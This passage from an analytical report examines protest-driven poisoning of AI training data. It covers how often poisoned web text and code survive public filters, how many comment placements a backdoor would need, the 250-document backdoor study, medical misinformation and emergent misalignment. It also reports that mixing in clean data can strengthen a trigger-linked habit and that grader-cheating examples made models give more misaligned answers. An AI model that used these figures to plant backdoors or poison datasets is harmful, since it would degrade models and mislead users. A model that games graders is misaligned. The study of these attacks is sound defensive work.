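The 93.6% figure applies only once somebody has uploaded the code to a public repository, because StarCoder2 is trained on files in those repositories and Poison Fountain serves web pages. A tool called Slopinator already uploads it automatically. Its users have moved from the fifth of the seven test cases, falsehoods on one's own site, to the sixth, where other programmers may find the code and build on it. The study didn't measure how often code that stays on a web page gets through the text filters.

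Nonsense is usually weaker poison, judging by the low rates for Nepenthes and Iocaine. But 69.1% of the archived pages from the blogger's trap survived FineWeb's filters, and 63.6% survived C4's. Their words were as meaningless as those in Nepenthes, but their layout was more like a normal article's. However, that trap reuses a small stock of pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates removes most of what a crawler collects there.

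Traps are better at wasting a crawler's time, and a website owner who only wants to do that does not need any text to reach a model. The researchers sent a crawler to an ordinary site and to a copy of Iocaine whose pages had the same size and number of links. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine, it had made 1,500 requests when it reached the researchers' limit, with 5,053 addresses still in its queue. A crawler's operator can avoid most of this waste by setting a limit for each site.

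All four pipelines are public, while the large AI companies keep theirs secret. A company could run code before training on it, or drop sites that Reddit users have named as sources of poison. Zhang and colleagues recommend both checks, but outsiders can't tell which companies already do them. The survival rates are therefore most reliable for people who train models with public data and filters, such as university groups and small developers.

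### Poison in comment sections

Creators are not the only people who could get poison into a crawl. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied someone who posts automated comments on other people's websites, much as propagandists flood social media. Their method, called HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

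P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

The first is the chance that a page lets outsiders add text. The team scanned 181,857 Common Crawl pages and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The second is the chance that the comment remains after software extracts the page's text. To avoid harming real websites, the team worked on stored copies and replaced existing comments with poisoned ones that averaged 37.5 words. Of these, 71.9% remained after extraction.

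The third is the chance that the page then passes curation, which the team estimated using the public filters behind a dataset called Dolma 3. General rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the English filters, and 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality filter, for an overall pass rate of 5.5%. The rate for pages with their original comments was only slightly higher, at 7.2%, so the poison accounted for little of the filtering.

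Multiplying the three gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. The team used the same method to rule out online advertisements as a route. Outsiders can buy space on millions of pages, but the team checked more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements that a crawler like Common Crawl's would store.

Earlier work planted a backdoor with 250 documents. To get that many into the final dataset, someone would need 250 ÷ 0.0013, or about 190,000 attempted placements. That figure includes pages without a comment section. Only 3.4% of the attempts, about 6,500, would involve a page where a comment was possible.

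The real number could be several times higher. In a larger sample of pages with comment sections, fewer than a quarter accepted comments from people without an account. Many sites also block bots in ways that don't show on a stored page, and the team did not test any live sites. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider feasible with automation.

Website owners who poison their own pages don't face the first obstacle, since they can publish whatever they like there. But the 250-document figure doesn't apply to Poison Fountain. It comes from documents that all trained a model to give the same response to the same trigger, whereas the errors in Poison Fountain's output differ every time.

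Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this destroys almost all artificial poison. Only 1.2% of documents with random characters still worked as poison after rewriting, and jailbreak triggers, which make a model give unsafe answers, survived in 6.7%. Fluent false claims survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore help much more against backdoors than against fluent false claims of the kind that ShieldFont and Poison Fountain produce.

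### Tests on trained models

A document in a training set may still have no effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected, so they can't say whether Poison Fountain has damaged one. Graf and colleagues tested how the kind of comments they had studied affects models. They chose three pairs of rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus, and wrote short questions and answers that always favoured one side. They mixed these into the training data of five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no bias towards either company would score 50%.

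The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that score when it made up 0.1% of the training data. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, used no poisoned data.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
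| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining on the poison shifted every model by about the same amount, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest. The public mostly uses instruction-tuned models. Even the largest model tested is tiny by commercial standards, though, and the same pattern may not hold for a model hundreds of times its size.

Much less poison was enough to shift the largest model before tuning. Its score rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training data. But the model trained on roughly 52 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, so 0.001% is still about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the study. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many into the dataset would take nearly eight million attempted placements. A novelist couldn't do that by hand, but someone with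 a large network of automated accounts might.

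## Estimating the damage to models and to the people who rely on them

Poisoned training data can make a model slightly worse at everything, or teach it one bad behaviour and leave its other abilities intact. The general decline depends on what share of the data is poisoned, so a fixed amount of poison does less harm as training sets grow. Teaching a model one bad behaviour may take only a few hundred documents, however much clean text the training set contains. Alarming claims about poisoning often imply that so few documents could also cause widespread damage, which would require poisoning a large share of the data.

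### The 250-document study

The small number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by a joint project of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

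The researchers picked this behaviour because they could measure it clearly without fine-tuning the model first. They used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work reliably on any model.

Larger models had trained on more clean text, about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about one in 620,000, or 0.00016%, was poisoned.

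| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the backdoor worked at least as well in the largest. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Ordinary text also rarely contains the backdoor's trigger, so training on it presumably does little to weaken the model's response to the trigger.

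Souly and colleagues tested how later training affected a different backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a more dangerous backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, without lowering their scores on general tests.

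### What 250 documents can't do

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* reported that this little corrupted data "can disrupt models regardless of their size". Birchtree's blog post *LLMs can be poisoned* mentions people sharing the study as proof that language models are fundamentally flawed. The researchers' organisations were more careful, and UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes only that such attacks "could be more feasible than previously believed".

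The models poisoned with the 250 documents wrote normally unless the trigger phrase appeared in a prompt or in a page they were reading, so a user would otherwise notice nothing. The largest model was small by commercial standards. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

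To repeat the result, creators would have to plant their own backdoor by publishing the same trigger with the same kind of response hundreds of times. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes don't do that, so any damage they cause must depend on how much of the training data their output makes up.

### How general quality falls

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's handling of ordinary text gets worse as the poisoned share, ε, increases. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the poison and compared their perplexity on clean text, where a lower figure means better prediction:

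Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

If the clean model has a perplexity of 10 and the poisoned one 10.2, then Δ is 0.02, or 2%. C sets the overall size of the damage, and a determines how quickly it shrinks when there is less poison. Halving the poison halves the damage if a is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if a is 2.

There is a simple reason to expect a to be 2. Training moves a model towards the bottom of a valley, where its error is lowest. A little poison shifts the model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, the error rises with the square of that distance, and therefore with ε². Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever poison changes the training objective smoothly and the valley curves upwards in every direction.

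Their language models didn't follow this rule, and the fitted value of a was not a whole number. To explain it, they solved a much simpler statistical model in which a few extreme examples carry a lot of the useful information. The model limits how much influence any one example can have. A loose limit lets it learn more from the informative examples but also gives poison more influence. With the best compromise between the two, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is:

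- Scarce clean data: a = q / (q + 2)
- Ample clean data: a = 2 − 2/q

Here a higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. If q is 2, then a is 0.5 when data is scarce and 1 when it is ample. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then reduce the damage to a tenth with scarce data and to a hundredth with ample data. If a model has seen only a few clean examples of something, one poisoned example can outweigh them, but thousands of clean examples would dilute it.

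The experiments used language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on web text that included either random characters or French responses to English prompts as poison. In the larger models, a started near 1 and rose during training, while in the smaller ones it fell. With random characters, both C and a were higher in larger models by the end of training. A higher C means more damage, but a higher a makes the damage fall faster as the share of poison shrinks, so the results don't show that large models are simply more fragile. Halder and colleagues also warn that the formula may fail at very small shares, and that applying their simple model to real language models relies on several untested assumptions.

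### Whether a protest could make a large model worse

Poison Fountain's makers want to damage AI systems in general, so their plan depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. Experiments with random noise suggest that a language model can tolerate a lot of it. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, on data containing up to 20% random tokens. The loss, the prediction error that training reduces, rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Average accuracy on four text-classification tests was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

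A model with low loss can still be harmed. When Ru and colleagues drew noise from a narrower range of tokens, loss was lower than with evenly spread noise. Average accuracy still fell by 1.4 percentage points with one of the two classifiers they tried, but it didn't fall with the other.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a similar resilience in models trained on about 9 billion tokens with incorrect data added. Even with a lot of incorrect data, performance on clean text got only modestly worse, but the researchers had trained the models for longer so that they still saw as much clean data as before. With the largest additions, training failed at the normal batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment). A developer facing that much poison would mainly need more computing time.

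Protesters are nowhere near poisoning such shares of the training data. Suppose they wanted to poison 1% of the 10 trillion tokens a company trains on. They would need 100 billion tokens, or 100 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If the company's filters kept 13% of poisoned documents, the rate at which FineWeb's filters kept Poison Fountain text, crawlers would have to collect about 770 million of them.

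For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from poisoning tools and crawler traps in six months of Common Crawl. If each had 1,000 tokens and got through the filters, they would make up about one token in 18 million. With an exponent of 1, the damage would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the damage from poisoning 1% of the data. The search covered only a few sites in one archive, so the real total is surely higher, but even a thousand times as many documents would make up less than 0.006% of the data. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) offers a simple measure of data quality, which is one minus the corrupted share. That training set would score 0.9999.

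A protest near the present scale therefore can't noticeably lower a large model's general quality. It might do more damage on a subject that few people write about, just as Nightshade needs far fewer pictures to poison a rare concept than a common one. The damage would then fall on the people who ask about that subject.

### False medical text

Researchers have studied that danger most directly in medicine. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues put false information about particular medical topics into a popular training dataset. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, New York University's medical centre. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in a summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), that models trained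 on such data could compromise patient safety.

That share is about six times the share in the training data of the largest model in the 250-document study. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would come to 100 million tokens, or 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. It is not clear whether poisoning a large model would take that many. False medical claims might behave like a backdoor, for which the number of documents matters more than the share. But unlike a made-up trigger phrase, they have to compete with correct medical text.

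*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that the corrupted models could still perform well on common benchmarks. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores could therefore pick a poisoned one. The paper recommends also checking answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

Carew, a physician who reviewed the paper for other doctors, points out that the finding is based on only one training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* exaggerated the result in claiming that "the entire training set becomes likely to propagate errors". A higher risk of harmful answers on the targeted topics doesn't make everything else the model learned unreliable.

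A health writer who used ShieldFont would serve crawlers altered medical advice, whereas an illustrator's poisoned pictures contain no medical claims. The writer's errors would probably differ from page to page, so they wouldn't all teach a model the same false claim. Still, a rule that protects poisoning on a creator's own site would cover this writer too unless it made an exception for dangerous subjects.

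### Flawed code and diluted poison

Another worry is that a model could learn more than bad programming from programmers who serve broken code. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that some of them then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in plenty of clean data to prevent such effects can backfire. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up habits from the output of another model that started out identical to it, even when the output seems unrelated. A copy fine-tuned on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written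 normally for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attribute the German habit to either. It tends to choose the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and the habit then doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula:

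L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is how much of the habit the model shows when the trigger appears, from 0 to 1. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, also from 0 to 1. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76.

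The team also tested examples in which a model told to care only about passing cheats on how its work is graded. A model fine-tuned on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% for the model without fine-tuning. When the cheating examples made up only 20% of an otherwise clean dataset, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed at 4.5%. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately could have judged them almost harmless and added them to a larger dataset.

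The insecure-code and dilution results both come from fine-tuning and do not carry over directly to poison on the web. The cheating test used only 970 examples, so 194 were enough to make up a fifth of the data. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and the effect they found needs a trigger that the poisoned examples share and the clean ones lack. In the German test, the effect also weakened again when the poison was so rare that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Web poison would usually be much rarer than that, and Poison Fountain's errors have no deliberate trigger. There is no evidence so far that broken code on websites has made any model hostile.

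Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, in tests separate from their 72 models. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. These results are most relevant to someone who builds a small dataset from a few websites or code repositories, because a single poisoned site could supply hundreds of the examples.

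### Who bears the harm

Large developers are the main target of people who want payment or consent, but they are the best protected. They can pay for better filters, test for known problems and train a model further if something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because attackers have to commit to their documents before the developer inspects the data and the trained model. But only developers who can afford the inspection have this advantage.

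University groups and small companies often can't clean their training data thoroughly. Ru and colleagues note that even random noise, which is easy to remove in theory, often stays in training data because computing resources are limited. Smaller developers are also more likely to rely on public datasets and filters. A small team may have no money to retrain a model, so one bad dataset could end a project.

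Volunteers who maintain open datasets can delete a poisoned page from the next release, but they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. A few people can also poison much more data through a shared source than through their own blogs or portfolios. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set. That is 270 times the share in the medical study.

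Users are the least able to protect themselves. A patient who asks about a drug or a programmer who copies a function usually doesn't know what the model was trained on, and good benchmark scores offer little reassurance. The risk is probably highest for questions on obscure subjects, where there is less correct text to outweigh the poisoned text and users are less likely to spot a mistake.

Defenders of poisoning can reply that the web is already full of falsehoods, and that a company selling answers should check what it trains on. This is a good reply to a company that ignored a clear opt-out and could have left the page alone. It is much weaker against a student developer who downloaded a public dataset in good faith, and it does not help a patient who gets a dangerous answer. Existing falsehoods also don't excuse new ones, especially ones designed to look correct.

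### Looking for a real incident

Some people have made AI products repeat nonsense. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning, which gained 46,000 followers after it was created in January 2026, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes how Google's AI Overviews presented Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

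Neither case is known to involve training data. Search summaries draw on pages that the system finds when someone asks a question, so a false page can affect the answer without changing the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says that for medical tools that look up documents, hostile instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Neither hoax protected anyone's creative work, and Wilkowski doubts that such manipulation counts as resistance to the exploitation of creators.

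No known harm to a user, such as a wrong medical answer or a broken program, has been traced to protective poisoning in a model's training data. Researchers have demonstrated planted behaviours and harmful medical answers, but only in models they poisoned themselves. Outside the laboratory, creators' tools have demonstrably caused more ordinary harm, such as confusing the ShieldFont reader with poor eyesight, and none of it depended on a model learning anything.

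The lack of traced incidents is only moderate evidence that poisoning has been harmless. Language models make many mistakes without being poisoned, and a user can't tell where a particular mistake came from. To trace an error to poisoning, an investigator would have to find the same unusual error, such as a mention of the nonexistent Fort Worth Astros, in both a poisoned page and the model's answer, and then show that the model had trained on that page. Normally, only the developer could confirm that it had.

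## Working out how much bargaining power poisoning gives

A company will pay for permission only if training without permission would cost it more, and only if paying would remove that cost. Harming a model therefore doesn't automatically give creators bargaining power. Poison may do too little damage for a large company to notice, and creators can't take it back once the company has paid.

### Strikes, poison and helping a competitor

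*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the power people have over technology companies whose products depend on the public's data. People can use this power by withholding their data in a strike, poisoning it, or giving it to a competitor.

Strikes raise the fewest legal problems, but small ones achieve little. A model trained on a huge collection barely improves with a little more data, so losing a little barely makes it worse. The same diminishing returns help a competitor that starts with almost no data. Vincent and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of its best possible performance by giving it their data. An illustrator could try this by licensing work to a developer that asks permission. But the competitor also needs money and customers, and the first company can still scrape whatever the illustrator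 posts.

Poisoning lets a small group do more damage than a data strike, in which people withhold their data, but it takes more effort and skill, relies on deception and may be illegal. If a company finds and deletes the poisoned data, the effect is the same as a strike, and some people may want that outcome. AdNauseam, a browser tool, clicks on every advertisement its user sees, which may make the user's click data so useless that a search engine has to discard it. Artists who poison their pictures so that developers discard them get the effect of a strike but can keep their portfolios online.

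Neither method does much about past training. *Have I Been Trained*, a search tool, lets artists check whether their pictures appear in public datasets such as LAION-5B, but *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) points out that opting out afterwards doesn't affect models already trained on them. Regulators can occasionally force a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its face-recognition models and the customer photos used to train them.

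### Simulated data strikes

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system. Strikers deleted all their ratings but kept using the service, so they got the same generic recommendations as a new user. The researchers measured how much of the benefit of personalized recommendations was lost when 30% of users took part. That turnout is plausible, since surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28% to 35% of consumers had boycotted or bought a product for political reasons.

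| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 1 million | 20 million |
| Number of strikers | 1,800 | 41,400 |
| Benefit lost, averaged over all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Much of the overall loss fell on the strikers, because the system no longer had data on their tastes. Creators can't count on that effect, because an image generator doesn't need an artist's portfolio to answer that artist's prompts. The last row is therefore the better guide to a creators' strike. With 20 times as many ratings, the strike did about a sixth of the damage to everyone else, and commercial training sets are far larger than that.

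Leaving the service had a much greater effect. On the smaller dataset, the system with full personalisation correctly ranked 77.4% of the films that users liked. A 30% strike lowered that to 76.7%, while a 30% boycott, in which people also stopped using the service, lowered it to 53.9%. Artists who cancel their subscriptions to a company's products may therefore put more pressure on it than artists who only withhold pictures.

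Strikes by people with similar tastes did more damage to recommendations for others like them than for everyone else. When half of the women in the smaller dataset went on strike, the system's accuracy fell by 0.38% for the other women and by 0.09% for everyone else. For a strike by horror fans, the ratio between the two drops was about seven to one. Creators who supply most of the material on a narrow subject might have a similar advantage, though the people who care most about that subject would suffer most.

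The closest test on language models is less encouraging for strikers. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without pages whose owners had opted out of crawling as of January 2025. Leaving those pages out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, though the study found signs that high-quality copyrighted sources may help with specialised subjects. A much broader withdrawal could do more harm.

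### How a small group can steer a model

Poisoners can have an effect with far fewer people if they coordinate. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group has to be to teach a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to link a signal with a label of the group's choice. The signal might be an invisible watermark in a video or an unusual character in a résumé. If the company trains the best possible classifier on the mixed data, and members can change both their items and the labels, then

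S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − α)/α

S(α), the group's success, is the chance that the classifier gives the chosen label to a new item with the signal added. α is the share of the training data that the group controls. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favours some other label for items with that signal. It is 0 if the chosen label is already the most likely, and it can't exceed 1.

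Suppose a group controls 0.5% of the data, so (1 − α)/α is 199, and Δ is 1, its worst case. If one ordinary item in 10,000 contains the signal, the group succeeds at least 98% of the time. If one in 100 does, the formula gives no guarantee. A company whose classifier falls short of the best possible one is harder to steer, and the guarantee weakens.

The team tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tagged each résumé with skills. When the simulated group added a rare character and changed the skill labels, it reliably controlled the tags by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole set, and it still couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

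This control is much like a backdoor, with the signal as its trigger. Freelancers who add the character benefit directly, because they get the tag they want. Creators who want a licence fee gain nothing from the model's mistake unless the company cares about it, and a company has little reason to care about a mistake that almost no customer sees. Mistakes about common concepts matter more to customers, but poisoning those concepts takes many more people than planting a rare signal.

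*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) found a similar gap between influence and damage when music fans reordered their playlists to promote a song. The strategy worked, but it only slightly affected the quality of the system's recommendations. That is good for other listeners, but it would give the fans very little to bargain with.

### Rival groups and careless members

Creators rarely act as one group. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee to several groups. For the best possible classifier it becomes

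S ≥ 1 − ξ × Δ × (1 − A)/α − ω × B/α

Here A is the share of the data that all the groups control together, and B is the share that belongs to groups with a different target label. ω (omega) is the largest share of any other group's data that contains this group's signal. If all the groups want the same label, B is 0 and the last term disappears. If an equally large rival wants another label and a quarter of its data contains this group's signal, the guarantee drops by 25 percentage points.

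Real losses can be larger. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups each succeeded almost every time when acting alone, but their success rates fell to nearly 25% when they acted at the same time. Artists using Nightshade could have the same problem. If one group tries to make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, and another tries to make it draw cars, they may weaken each other's effect, although a group that is satisfied with any wrong picture has less to lose.

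Members' mistakes can also make a group less effective. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes résumé experiments in which some members used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In the worst cases, this lowered the group's success from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with twice as much data and a 40% error rate. Campaigns that recruit strangers through social media will probably have trouble keeping the error rate low.

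A group may not know what other groups are doing. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) lets each group calculate a guarantee from its own data and partial information about the others, and the guarantees held for classifiers trained on altered US census data. The company can also respond. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) found that collective action was less effective under differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. Companies use this kind of training to protect privacy, but it tends to make models less accurate, so a company would have to weigh the lost accuracy against the damage prevented.

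### What a developer would pay

A simple model helps to turn damage into a price. Suppose a developer wants some pictures and has three choices. It can license them, drop them from the training set or take them without permission. Let V be what the pictures add to the developer's profit, compared with training on everything else. Let C be the expected cost of taking them:

C = cost of filtering or cleaning + damage that remains + legal risk

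A licence at price p leaves the developer with V − p. Dropping the pictures leaves it with nothing gained or lost, and taking them leaves V − C. It will buy the licence only if the price is no higher than V, or it would rather drop the pictures, and no higher than C, or it would rather take them. So

highest acceptable price = the smaller of V and C

Suppose an association of illustrators offers a developer a joint collection that would add $500,000 to the developer's profit (all numbers here are invented). If the developer takes the pictures without permission, it has a 2% chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $100,000. Moderately effective poison would cost the developer $50,000 to clean and do another $150,000 of damage. With a better cleaning tool, it would pay $5,000 and suffer no damage. Very strong poison would do $2 million of damage even after cleaning, but the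 developer can tell which pictures are poisoned and leave them out at almost no cost.

| What the illustrators do | Cost of taking the pictures | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Post ordinary pictures | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Post moderately poisoned pictures | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Do the same, but the developer has a better cleaning tool | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Post very strongly poisoned pictures | $2,150,000 | $500,000 |
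| Keep the pictures out of the developer's reach | Impossible to take | $500,000 |

Poison can raise the price, but a developer that can identify and drop the pictures will never pay more than they are worth. A complete strike would raise the price to the same $500,000 without putting anything false online. Poison's advantage is that the illustrators can keep showing their work, which may matter a lot to people who find clients online. The better cleaning tool removes nearly all of that advantage, and researchers have already built tools to clean images poisoned with Nightshade.

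Poison also matters less when creators have a stronger legal position. If the developer had a 10% chance of losing the lawsuit instead of 2%, its legal risk would be $500,000, and it would pay the full value of ordinary pictures even without poison.

These figures are upper limits, and a company with few rivals can often pay much less. *Market Design for AI* (2026), an economic model of creators and an AI company, finds that a dominant buyer profits by setting prices so low that creators put in less effort than society would want. An illustrator who can sell to only one developer may have to accept a small part of the $500,000.

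### Damage to other people's data

The limit changes if the developer can't easily find the poison. Suppose the association's pictures are scattered through a public dataset without names, where they would do $1 million of damage to what the model learns from other people's pictures. Finding and removing them would cost $400,000. Refusing a deal now costs the developer at least $400,000, even if it never wanted the association's work. It would pay up to

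V + the smaller of the search cost and the damage to other data

which is $900,000 for clean pictures worth $500,000 and a complete list of the poisoned ones. The extra $400,000 comes entirely from the threat to other people's data. Nightshade works this way when it targets a common concept, because most of the pictures from which a model learns "dog" belong to photographers who never joined the campaign.

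Gaining this extra bargaining power would also harm other people. A university group that uses the same public dataset suffers the damage but may have no money for a settlement, and users get worse answers while the two sides negotiate. In MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), the researcher Alkhatib asked whether poisoning might just create more work for content moderators and the people who label and clean data. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent and colleagues write that poisoning shared resources such as Wikipedia would very likely do much more harm than good.

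The association would probably get less than $900,000. Once a company has a detector for one poisoning tool, it can use it to check everyone's pictures and spread the $400,000 over many disputes. And if other artists have poisoned the same dataset, the company has to search it whether or not it pays this group. Poisoning therefore adds the most bargaining power for a group that controls most of the poisoned pictures, which individual artists using a free tool do not.

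### Making a credible threat

A threat works only if the developer believes that agreeing will help. The developer needs to know what the creators want, and there must be someone who can make an agreement for them. The creators also have to be able to stop the damage. Poisoning tools differ widely in how well they meet these three conditions.

| Tool | What the developer would have to do | Who could make a deal | What they could stop |
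|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Ask the artist for permission | Each artist separately | The artist can supply uncloaked originals |
| Nightshade | License pictures before training | Each artist separately | Future poison and, for their own work, the need to use poisoned copies |
| ShieldFont | Get consent before training | The website's owner | Future altered text, by removing the font |
| Crawler trap | Stay out of the trap | Nobody needs to | The cost ends when the crawler leaves |
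| Poison Fountain | Nothing short of giving up AI would satisfy its makers | No one with a reason to settle | The makers could close the service but want the damage to continue |

Crawler traps work best here, at least for keeping crawlers off a site. The crawler's developer can comply without negotiating, and complying saves it money immediately. But if the site's robots.txt file doesn't disallow the trap, as with Nepenthes, a crawler that follows the file has no warning to obey. Traps also give the developer no reason to pay for the real pages, since it can go elsewhere.

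Nightshade is clearly meant to push AI companies to license artists' work, but making a deal is hard. A company that pays 1,000 artists still faces poisoned images from everyone else who uses the program, and no organisation can promise that they will all stop.

Nobody can recall poisoned pictures from archives and other people's datasets. Payment won't undo the damage they have already done, so that damage gives a developer no reason to pay. Creators have more bargaining power if they announce their terms before releasing any poisoned pictures, although a company may then doubt that they will carry out the threat.

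Vincent and colleagues suggest that a group could poison some of its data and offer an "antidote" in return for concessions. For pictures, the antidote could be clean originals and a list of every poisoned file. The group would have to keep good records from the start, and the developer would have trouble checking that the list was complete. The group would also lose most of its bargaining power once it handed over the list, so it would want the concessions first. Both sides would probably need a trusted third party or concessions made in stages.

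Creators could solve the problem of who negotiates by forming a joint venture, an organisation that pools their work and licenses it on agreed terms. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes such ventures, which would also block AI training that hasn't been negotiated. The ventures would need decent estimates of what their data is worth. They might also break competition law, which can treat joint price-setting by independent sellers as a cartel, so the paper proposes that regulators declare a safe harbour. A joint venture would not need poison to bargain, because it could use a strike alone.

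### Free-riding

Even a promising campaign may struggle to recruit members. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic argument by the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a person who joins a group gets a benefit S(α) and pays a cost c in time or money, while someone who stays out still gets a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) − c > γ × S(α), or

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

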